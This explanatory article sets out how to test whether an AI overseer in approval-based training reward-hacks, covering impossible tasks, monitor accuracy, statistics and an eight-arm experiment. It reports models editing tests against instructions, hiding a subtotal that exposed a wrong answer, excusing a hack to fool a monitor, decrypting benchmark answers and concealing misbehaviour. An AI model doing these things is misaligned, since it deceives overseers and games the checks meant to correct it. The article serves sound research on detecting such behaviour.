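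In another case, the model calculated an answer of $3,300 to an accounting question, which wasn't one of the options. It guessed that the expected answer was $3,600 and decided to leave out a subtotal that would have exposed the mismatch. A model that can identify what to hide can probably recognise the same trick in someone else's work. But Anthropic didn't report asking the model to judge either action, and a model that recognises a hack might not give it a low score.

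Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 both as a programmer and as a monitor that looked for cheating in transcripts. As a programmer, like other Claude models, it cheated mostly by editing tests, against explicit instructions. As monitors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86–89% of the hacks on short programs. On repository tasks, Sonnet 4 caught only 42–50% and Opus 4 57–65%.

These results suggest that a model can condemn most simple hacks and still commit some itself. They don't show what an agent would learn from the model's approval, because that depends on whether the model approves the same hacks every time.

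For example, suppose an honest action always scores 0.8, while a hack scores 0 when the overseer notices it and 1 when it doesn't. If the overseer misses each hack 10% of the time at random, a hack scores 0.1 on average, and training removes it. But if the overseer always catches nine of ten kinds of hack and always misses the other, the missed kind scores 1 every time. Training then teaches the agent that hack, although the overseer misses 10% of hacks in both cases.

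### Applying the agent's checks to the overseer

The most direct test is to have the overseer do the tasks itself and to apply the same checks that researchers use on the agent. Farquhar and colleagues built a check for each of their three environments, and all three checks can be adapted to an overseer.

In the programming task, the overseer writes ten tests and then a program, and researchers run the program on tests that the overseer hasn't seen. A program that passes the overseer's tests but fails the unseen ones may be a hack or an honest mistake. Examining the overseer's tests helps to distinguish the two. Researchers can write a few faulty programs for each problem, such as one that capitalises only the first word of a sentence, and count how many pass the overseer's tests. If most do, the tests are too easy, whether or not the overseer made them easy on purpose.

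In the lending task, the overseer decides on each application twice, with only the applicant's nationality changed. A language model may give different answers to identical questions, so some decisions will change by chance. Random changes should favour each nationality about equally often. Suppose that in 500 pairs, the overseer accepts only the Welsh version 30 times and only the English version 10 times. The net difference is 20 pairs, or 4%, with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 6.5%. That would be good evidence that nationality affects the overseer's decisions, even though both versions got the same decision in 92% of pairs.

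For the camera game, researchers would describe the board in words and record whether a box blocks the camera when the overseer pushes the boxes into the hole. They should also report how often the overseer gets any box in, because an overseer that can't play the game won't hack it, as with the poorly trained agents in Heath's experiment.

Researchers also have to decide how much to tell the overseer about the scoring. A trained agent learns what earns reward, but an overseer told only to book a table may not know that a checker looks for the word "confirmed". Its hacking rate could then be low only because it doesn't know what to hack. Testing the overseer with and without a description of the checker would show how much this matters. If it hacks only when it knows the scoring rule, developers who use direct choice can easily avoid this by not telling it the rule.

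### Tasks that only cheating can pass

Hacks may be too rare to measure on ordinary tasks, so developers should also test the overseer on impossible tasks. In the booking example, they could build restaurant websites with no free tables and leave the demonstration mode in place. An honest overseer would report that it couldn't make a booking, and any report of a confirmed booking would be a hack.

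Half of the restaurants should have tables. Otherwise, an overseer that always gave up would get a perfect score for honesty.

The tasks also need checking. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to alter the tests for their repository tasks, then ran the altered tests on both the known correct solution and the unchanged repository. They discarded any task where either one passed, which removed 8.8% of the tasks with one wrong value and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. The instructions must also make clear which action is dishonest. If a developer asks for a program that passes all the tests, a model that follows a wrong test may be doing what it thinks the developer wants.

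An overseer's hacking rate in ordinary use depends partly on how many tasks are impossible, so its rate on impossible tasks alone doesn't predict it. Suppose an overseer hacks on 54% of impossible tasks and 1% of possible ones, and 5% of real tasks are impossible. Its overall rate would be about 3.7%, and nearly three-quarters of its hacks would be on impossible tasks.

Impossible tasks should also be made from both easy and hard originals. Zhong and colleagues expected more cheating on harder repository tasks, but found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier ones. They note that a model may need to understand the repository even to take a shortcut. A test that uses only very difficult tasks could therefore make the overseer look more honest than it is.

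### Showing the overseer known hacks

Researchers can test the overseer as a judge by showing it hacks they have already identified. These can include hacks that ordinary RL agents learned in MONA's environments, hacks by other models, and the overseer's own hacks from the tests above. The overseer should see its own hacks without the history that produced them, because Pan and colleagues found that a model judged its own revised essays more accurately when a fresh copy of the model saw only the final version.

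The overseer should use the same prompt as in approval training. A monitor told to look for cheating may catch a hack that it would score highly if asked only how useful the action looked. For a multi-step hack, the overseer should see each step separately and without its results. In the programming task, for instance, it would score the trivial tests before seeing the program that exploits them.

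The test should pair each hack with an honest action from the same situation, because training responds to the difference between their scores. A hack that scores 0.6 is a problem if the honest action scores 0.5, but not if it scores 0.9. Researchers can have the overseer score each pair 20 times. If the hack scores higher only twice, and the gap between the scores is about the same size each time, training should remove the hack. If the hack scores higher 18 times, the overseer is consistently making an error that an agent could learn to exploit.

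An overseer can miss a hack when the agent gives a plausible excuse for it. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a database tool from relying on outdated option names, but an altered test still expected the old name to take priority. The model kept the old behaviour and justified it as backward compatibility. Claude Opus 4, acting as monitor, accepted this explanation, although the old behaviour contradicted the purpose of the task. If an agent can explain its actions to the overseer, researchers should test the overseer on the same hack with and without the excuse.

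Recording the overseer's reasoning is also worthwhile, since the score may not follow from it. Anthropic describes a case where Claude Opus 5 had to estimate how likely some code was to compile. It settled on 0.85 several times in its reasoning, then answered 0.82 without explaining the change. In the camera game, the scores of good and bad moves are so close that an unexplained change of 0.03 could put a bad move above a good one.

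### Changing the conditions

The overseer's hacking rate also depends on how long it thinks, how many attempts it gets and what it can access. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models. All six hacked more often at high effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. But every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced hacking. With reasoning turned off, the two Claude models hacked at least as often as at any other effort level.

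Giving an overseer more time to reason before each action may improve its performance, but may also make it more likely to notice a loophole. Developers should test the overseer at the effort level they plan to use and at least one other level for comparison.

In *ImpossibleBench*, letting models submit several times, with feedback on the failed tests, raised their average success rate on the original repository tasks from 80% to 83%, and their average cheating rate on the versions with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. Giving models the option to stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but changed Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

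Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but left other hacks possible.

Developers who test many conditions may be tempted to keep the one with the fewest hacks. Three prompts, two levels of effort and two limits on attempts make 12 conditions. If the true hacking rate is 1% in all of them and each gets 300 runs, there is about a 45% chance that at least one shows no hacks. Developers should retest the condition they choose on new tasks before relying on its result.

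### How many runs are enough

If an overseer never hacks in 300 independent runs, its true rate could still be about 1%. An overseer with a hacking rate $p$ gets through all 300 runs without a hack with probability $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.99\%$$

For small rates, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs with no hacks.

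*Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) describes a rare hack in which a model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. The article reports that such solutions occurred at a rate of 0.24% with a single agent and 0.87% with several agents working together. At these rates, a test of 300 runs would miss the single-agent behaviour about half the time and the multi-agent behaviour about 7% of the time.

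Small samples are also a problem when hacks are common. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week replication project, mentions ten runs, of which seven looked like genuine attempts. If the other three were hacks, the 95% interval for the hacking rate runs from 11% to 60%. GPT-5's 2.9% rate on short programs (three of 103 problems) has an interval of about 1% to 8%.

These calculations treat every run as independent, but repeated runs of one task usually give similar results. Suppose researchers run ten tasks 30 times each, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.1. The 300 runs then carry about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the upper bound on the hacking rate when no hacks are seen rises to 3.8%. In the sales setting, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran one prompt 100 times for each result. Their error bars describe that prompt well,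 but don't cover how the model would behave in other sales offices. Adding new tasks is usually more useful than repeating the same ones.

Comparing an overseer with an agent takes more runs than testing the overseer alone. To distinguish hacking rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level, each needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

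runs. For rates of 1% and 3%, this comes to roughly 770 runs for the overseer and 770 for the agent. For rates of 10% and 30%, about 60 each would do. Impossible tasks are useful partly for this reason, because they can make differences between models visible in a much smaller experiment.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Researchers can't always read every transcript, so they may use a language model to flag hacks. If the detector catches a share $s$ of hacks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean runs, the observed rate $q$ and the true rate $p$ are related by

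$$q=sp+f(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose the detector catches 70% of hacks, wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, and flags 3% of all runs. The true rate of hacking is then $0.02/0.69$, or about 2.9%. This is close to the observed 3% only because the errors nearly cancel. In 1,000 runs there would be about 29 hacks, and the detector would miss nine of them and wrongly flag ten clean runs. If the detector caught only 42% of hacks, the lowest figure in *ImpossibleBench*, the true rate would be 4.9%.

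When hacks are rare, the false-alarm rate needs the most careful measurement. Suppose a detector flags 3% of runs, and researchers know it catches 70% of hacks but estimate its false-alarm rate from three flags in 300 clean runs. The 95% interval for that rate is about 0.3% to 2.9%, so the corrected hacking rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3.8%, which is too wide a range to be useful. Reading all the flagged runs avoids most of this problem and requires only 30 transcripts per thousand runs.

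Reading the flagged runs doesn't reveal the hacks that the detector missed. Researchers can estimate how many it misses by adding known hacks to the transcripts and counting how many it flags. If a detector that catches 70% of hacks flags nothing in 300 runs, the upper bound on the hack rate is about 1.4%, rather than the 1% it would be if the detector caught every hack.

### What "no more hacking than the agent" means

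Failing to find a difference wouldn't confirm the guess that the overseer hacks no more than a MONA agent. Suppose the overseer hacks in 3 of 50 runs and the agent in 1 of 50. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the overseer's true rate could be about 10 percentage points higher than the agent's.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper treatment is not much worse than a standard one. They use a non-inferiority test, in which they choose a margin beforehand, which is the largest difference they would accept. Here, the difference would be the overseer's hacking rate minus the agent's, and the overseer would pass if the upper bound on that difference fell below the margin.

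For example, suppose the margin is 2 percentage points, and in 400 runs each the overseer hacks six times and the agent four times. The observed difference is 0.5 points, and its one-sided 95% upper bound is about 1.8 points. The overseer passes, but it would have failed with a margin of 1 point. If both true rates were 1%, an 80% chance of passing would require about 310 runs each for the 2-point margin and about 1,220 each for the 1-point margin. (These figures are approximate, since the usual formulas are less accurate when there are only a few hacks.)

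The margin should depend on how much harm a hack does. A margin of 2 percentage points allows an overseer to hack in nearly 3% of runs when the agent hacks in 1%, almost three times as often. That may be acceptable for restaurant bookings, where someone can call to check, but it would be hard to defend for loans. Harmful hacks probably need a separate margin from trivial ones.

### When a clean result is misleading

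An overseer that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for statements by models that they suspected they were being evaluated, and found very few. They regard this count as a lower bound, since a model can suspect a test without saying so and most of the models showed only part of their reasoning. They also cite an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed such suspicions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

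The decrypted benchmark shows that recognising a test doesn't always make a model more honest. A model that recognises a test may hack more or less often than it would in ordinary use. Researchers can reduce this problem by basing some tests on real tasks, with the same websites, tools and instructions that the overseer will later use.

The checks may also miss the hack. Held-out tests can have the same gaps as the overseer's tests, particularly if a related model wrote both. Swapping nationalities won't reveal discrimination by occupation, and recording whether a box blocks the camera won't detect another way of fooling it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar concern about Anthropic's evaluations. Because the judges came mostly from the same model family as the model under test, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Using a judge from a different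 developer would help, though models trained on similar data could still miss some of the same problems.

More capable overseers may be better at avoiding detection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what its reasoning reveals and at completing side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see. It would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

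The same detector can also miss a larger share of the agent's hacks than of the overseer's. An agent trained on approval tends to learn hacks that the overseer rates highly, and a detector similar to the overseer may miss them. Suppose both hack in 3% of runs, but the detector catches 80% of the overseer's hacks and only 40% of the agent's. With no false alarms, the overseer appears to hack in 2.4% of runs and the agent in 1.2%, so the overseer's measured rate is twice the agent's even though their true rates are equal. Researchers should therefore measure the detector's accuracy separately for each, using known hacks of the kind that each one produces.

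## How to run the comparison

A small team could compare direct choice with approval training on MONA's programming task, in which a model writes ten tests and then a program. The task has only two steps, allows both single-step and multi-step hacks, and includes held-out tests that make ground-truth performance easy to measure. The team would need an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train, because Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini with a partly proprietary procedure. They published the code for the camera-blocking grid, so the team could rehearse the experiment there on an ordinary computer.

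A longer task, such as booking restaurants, would be more realistic but riskier to start with. David Lindner told Filan that the MONA team first tried much more complex environments, where the agents rarely explored strategies that reinforcement learning could build on. He expects this to be much easier with newer models.

### Eight arms

Medical researchers call the groups in a trial its arms. This experiment needs eight.

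| Arm | Who does the task | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | Agent | No training |
| Overseer writing | Overseer | No training |
| Overseer selecting | Agent proposes eight versions of each step, and the overseer picks one | No training |
| Overseer with rollback | Overseer, which can run its program and revise it | No training |
| Copying | Agent | The overseer's own tests and programs |
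| MONA, approval only | Agent | The overseer's scores for the tests and the program |
| MONA with outside feedback | Agent | The overseer's scores for the tests, and the results of running the program |
| Ordinary RL | Agent | The same rewards as MONA with outside feedback, but the program's reward also counts towards the tests |

The question about MONA calls for comparing programs the overseer writes with programs written by an agent that MONA trains on approval alone. In the approval-only arm, the overseer reads and scores each program without running it. Any improvement in the agent therefore comes only from the overseer's judgement, which was not the case in the published experiments with language models.

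Comparing approval-only MONA with overseer selection shows what training adds. Both arms use the same overseer scores, but MONA trains the agent on them, while overseer selection uses them to pick one of eight proposed actions. If the two perform equally well, the benefit of training is that the agent takes less compute to run.

The copying arm and approval-only MONA both produce an agent that runs without the overseer, and the two agents need the same compute to run. The copying agent learns to imitate the overseer's actions, while the MONA agent learns to take actions the overseer approves of. The difference in their performance is the one-step improvement over imitation that Theorem C.4 describes. The gap between the copying agent and the overseer measures how much skill is lost in copying.

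Rollback lets the overseer run its program and see which tests fail, so the fair comparison is to MONA with outside feedback, which also learns from running programs. The overseer should be able to revise the program but not the tests. Otherwise it could replace a failed test with an easier one, which is the multi-step hack the task allows.

As in the original experiment, MONA with outside feedback and ordinary RL receive identical rewards and differ only in which actions get credit for them. If ordinary RL never learns to write trivial tests in this version of the task, the absence of multi-step hacking in the other arms is little evidence that those methods prevent it.

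### Keeping the arms comparable

In the first round, the overseer and the agent should be the same base model. With the same prompt and the same time to think, the untrained agent and the overseer should then get the same score for what they write. A difference would mean that the team had overlooked something in the setup. The team should also run a version in which the overseer can think as long before writing as it does before scoring. Training the agent to copy the overseer becomes informative in that version, because an agent that answers quickly can then learn from the results of the overseer's long thinking.

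Later rounds should keep the same agent but replace the overseer, first with a larger model from the same family and then with a smaller one. Earlier experiments suggest that letting the overseer choose actions will work better than training on its approval when the overseer is larger. A smaller overseer gives the agent more room to surpass it, but also to exploit it.

Running all four trained arms with three overseers, and five random seeds per overseer, would take 60 training runs. The team could avoid a third of these runs by training only the copying and approval-only agents in the later rounds.

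No arm should have a handicap that the others lack, such as the MONA agent's instruction to write bad code. Choosing problems that the model solves about half the time is a better way to leave room for improvement.

All arms also need the same information and the same tuning effort. If an agent learns from test results on a thousand practice problems, the overseer's prompt should include a sample of those problems and results. A team that tries ten learning rates for the agent should also try ten prompts for the overseer, using practice problems for both.

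Matching the amount of computation is harder. If writing a program takes 1,000 tokens and scoring one takes 500, selecting from eight proposals uses 12,000 tokens. In at least one version of the test, the overseer writing its own program should therefore get 12,000 tokens of thought.

A chess result gives an idea of how much this can matter. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, in two ways. In one, Stockfish rated every legal move separately for 50 milliseconds and played the highest-rated one. In the other, it had 1.5 seconds to choose a move, which is about the same total time because a position has roughly 30 legal moves. Its Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) was 2935 when it chose directly and 2711 when it rated the moves separately. A player with that lead should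 win about 78% of the points in a match. Choosing directly probably did better because a single search can spend most of its time on the promising moves. A language model that scores proposals one at a time may similarly waste thought on weak ones.

Results also vary between training runs, so the team should train each arm with several random seeds, whereas Heath mostly used one. Suppose an agent's ground-truth score has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across seeds. The 95% interval for the difference between two trained arms is then about ±5.8 points with five seeds per arm and about ±3.8 with ten. Five seeds would therefore be enough to detect a large advantage, but not one of three or four points.

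### Telling the three outcomes apart

An agent trained on approval may copy the overseer, impress it with useless actions, or find better actions. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how often the agent's action matches the overseer's, how much more approval the agent's action gets than the overseer's, and how much better it performs on the ground truth.

Two programs rarely match word for word, so the team should compare what they do. It can count two programs as matching if they give the same outputs on a few hundred inputs, and two sets of tests as matching if they catch the same faulty programs.

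The match rate needs a baseline, because the overseer doesn't always choose the same action in the same situation. If it takes action A 70% of the time and action B 30% of the time, two of its own attempts match only 58% of the time, so an agent with a match rate of 60% could be copying it almost perfectly. An agent that always takes A would match it 70% of the time.

| Match with the overseer | Approval compared with the overseer's own actions | Ground-truth performance compared with the overseer | Likely reading |
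|---|---|---|---|
| About as high as the overseer's match with itself | Same | Same | The agent copies the overseer |
| Lower | Higher | Same or worse | The agent has learned to impress the overseer |
| Lower | Higher | Better | The agent has found better actions |
| Lower | Same | Same | The agent has found different but equally good actions |
| Lower | Same or lower | Better | The agent has learned something the overseer doesn't recognise, probably from outside feedback |
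| Lower | Lower | Worse | Training has failed, or the agent lacks the ability |

As the last row shows, an agent can perform poorly without reward hacking. The low success rate of Heath's agent with learned approval, for example, probably belongs in that row.

Averages can hide a mixture of these outcomes. If the agent does better than the overseer on 15 problems out of 100 and worse on 10, its overall gain is 5 points, even though it may have fooled the overseer on all of those 10. To check for this, the team can examine the problems where the agent and the overseer wrote different tests. For each one, the overseer writes 20 programs starting from the agent's tests and 20 starting from its own, and the team grades them all with the held-out tests. The difference in average score between the two groups estimates the difference in $Q_\pi$, the expected result if the overseer finishes the task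 from a given set of tests.

With 200 such problems, this takes 8,000 programs. The estimate for a single problem has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, but the average over all 200 has a standard error of about 1 point. The team can then sort the problems by how much more approval the agent's tests received than the overseer's own tests. If the agent's tests result in worse programs than the overseer's on the problems where the approval gap is largest, the agent has been exploiting the overseer, even if it performs better on average.

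The team should repeat the three measurements at several points during training, since an agent may improve first and start exploiting errors later. The team also has to decide in advance which saved version of the agent to report, because picking the one with the best score on the final test problems would give the trained arms an advantage that the overseer doesn't have.

### Scoring runs that contain hacks

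The team should also decide before the experiment how to score a run that contains a hack, because the rule can change the result a great deal. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR excluded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several informative long tasks had no data left. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measure of the model's abilities.

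The same choice could reverse the result of this experiment. Suppose the overseer and the agent each attempt 100 problems:

| | Overseer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 60 | 55 |
| Hacks | 5 | 25 |
| Honest failures | 35 | 20 |
| Score if hacks count as failures | 60% | 55% |
| Score if hacks count as successes | 65% | 80% |
| Score if hacked runs are left out | 63% | 73% |

A team that chose the rule for handling hacked runs after seeing the data could report either arrangement as the winner. Leaving those runs out favours the agent here, probably because models tend to hack problems they can't solve honestly.

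Counting hacks as failures is the best main rule, since the aim is to get the task done as intended. This can understate a model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. The team can check this by closing the loophole and rerunning those problems.

The written rule must also cover mixed cases. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In the programming task, an agent might write ten trivial tests and then a correct program. The program passes the held-out tests, so the run should count as a success, but the team should record the trivial tests separately because similar tests would miss a mistake on the next problem.

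### When training pays for itself

If the arms perform about equally well, cost decides between them. As an illustration, suppose that training the agent costs $50,000, and that each step costs $0.02 with the overseer and $0.002 with the agent. These are made-up figures, not market prices. The agent has paid for its training after

$$\frac{50{,}000}{0.02-0.002}\approx2.8\text{ million steps}$$

At twenty clicks per booking, this is about 139,000 bookings. A service with 500 bookings a day would take about nine months to reach that number, and by then the restaurants' websites may have changed enough that the agent needs retraining.

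Small differences in performance can outweigh the savings. The agent saves $0.36 per booking. If it fails 5 percentage points more often than the overseer and each failure costs $2, the saving shrinks to $0.26 and the break-even point rises to about 192,000 bookings. If a failure costs more than $7.20, the agent never pays for itself.

Copying the overseer is cheaper. If 100,000 of its actions were enough to train a good copy, collecting them would cost $2,000, and the savings from using the copy would cover that after about 111,000 steps. This leaves out the cost of the training itself, which would also be lower than for reinforcement learning. Approval training would cost about $48,000 more, so it would have to perform enough better than the copy to justify the difference. If it raised the success rate by 2 percentage points, and each additional successful booking were worth $5, recovering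 the extra cost would take 480,000 booking attempts.

The experiment should be much cheaper than this. Farquhar and colleagues trained with batches of 16. At that batch size, a run of 1,000 training steps would need 32,000 scores in the approval-only arm, or $640 at $0.02 per score. Lindner warned Filan that approval is expensive to produce in practice, and it may cost more than MONA saves on computation. In some of the team's experiments, though, MONA needed less data because it quickly reinforced good first steps and the agent then explored from those.

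### Filan's Go experiment

Filan proposed training a Go program on the value function of a 5-dan amateur, which would compare the two arrangements in a setting where performance is easy to measure. He suggested using an online Go bot of about that strength as the overseer, perhaps with some ability to look ahead. Lindner noted that open-source versions of AlphaGo exist and that training such systems is no longer very hard. Filan thought a graduate student might be able to do it, possibly with computing power donated by volunteers.

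A 9×9 board would require less computation, since it has 81 points instead of 361. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) trained each kind of agent with five seeds in 9×9 Go and in chess, had every saved version play every other, and put all of them on one Elo scale. A Go version of the comparison could rate four players the same way: the amateur bot, the same bot playing whichever move its value function rates highest, an agent that copies the bot, and an agent trained on its approval.

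Researchers can use Go to test whether the agent exploits the amateur's mistakes. If it does, the amateur's approval will keep rising while the agent's Elo rating falls. Go isn't suitable for testing whether MONA prevents multi-step hacking, because ordinary RL would reward the agent for winning, which is exactly what the designers want, so there would be no hacking to prevent.

### What chess results suggest

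Published chess results cover parts of this experiment. Ruoss and colleagues measured how well two programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, play without searching ahead. Each program has a policy network, which suggests moves, and a value network, which rates positions.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | Both, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
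| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Choosing moves with the value network instead of the policy network added 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. This is similar to having an overseer consult its own scores instead of acting on its first idea. It took no further training, although rating the position after every legal move takes more computation. Looking ahead added more than 400 further points. Beating only the policy network would therefore be weak evidence in favour of training an agent on approval.

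Ruoss and colleagues also compared learning from an expert's evaluations with copying its moves. They had Stockfish rate every legal move in positions from ten million human games, then trained some networks to predict the ratings and others to predict the best move. The networks that predicted the best move scored lower, perhaps partly because they had less data, since each position supplied about 29 ratings but only one best move. The same imbalance could affect the programming experiment if the overseer scores many attempts at each problem but writes only one solution for the copying agent.

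Their best network, which learned from the ratings, reached an Elo of 2299 in their tournament. Stockfish, run the same way as when it produced the ratings, reached 2711, so the network would take less than 9% of the points against it on average. This fits the pattern that a much stronger overseer should do the task itself. However, the network learned from a fixed set of ratings, so unlike an agent in approval training, it never searched for moves that Stockfish overrates.

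*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) describes a design much closer to MONA with approval only. A language model proposes a single chess move, and a frozen network scores the move by predicting the chance of winning after it. The network comes from Ruoss and colleagues and is the same size as their best player. In another version, the language model gets a reward only for matching the best move, so that version is more like the copying arm.

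An agent trained on its overseer's approval may learn much less than the overseer knows. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports that an earlier chess model, which reasoned in words, stopped improving under reinforcement learning well below expert level because it lacked a basic understanding of chess. The paper's own model reached a similar limit on move quality, although reinforcement learning reduced its illegal moves and stopped it from falsely claiming checkmate. The judge network in the 2025 experiment belongs to a family whose best member plays at grandmaster level against humans online. If an agent trained on the judge's scores stops below expert level, letting the judge choose the moves would work far better.

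The form of the reward also matters, so a team running the approval-only arm should try more than one way of turning the overseer's judgement into a reward before concluding that approval training doesn't work. In *ChessArena* (2025), a language model trained on a continuous score for each move did significantly worse than one trained on a discrete reward. The researchers suspect that learning to rank all legal moves is unnecessary, and that the model may have collected partial rewards without fully exploring the best moves. But rewarding only the best move made training collapse, probably because the model earned a reward too rarely.

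The comparison should also measure the agent's performance on whole tasks. *VAM* (2026) compared two sources of chess positions for training a language model: a fixed collection and the model's own games against a chess engine. The fixed collection led to better results on puzzles that require one move, but the model's own games led to better play over full games. An agent could likewise get high approval for each step and still do worse on the whole task.

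For a chess version of Filan's experiment, the amateur could be a network trained on human games. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) uses a network with one output that predicts the move a human would play and another that predicts the result if both sides keep playing like humans. The predicted move would represent the action the overseer would choose itself. The predicted result would serve as the approval, in nearly the form Theorem C.4 requires, and Stockfish could measure the true quality of the moves.

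As in Go, the main comparison would be between the trained agent and a program that always plays the legal move with the highest score, using the same scores the agent was trained on. A tie would not show that the two methods perform equally well at writing emails or code, where the overseer can't score every possible action.
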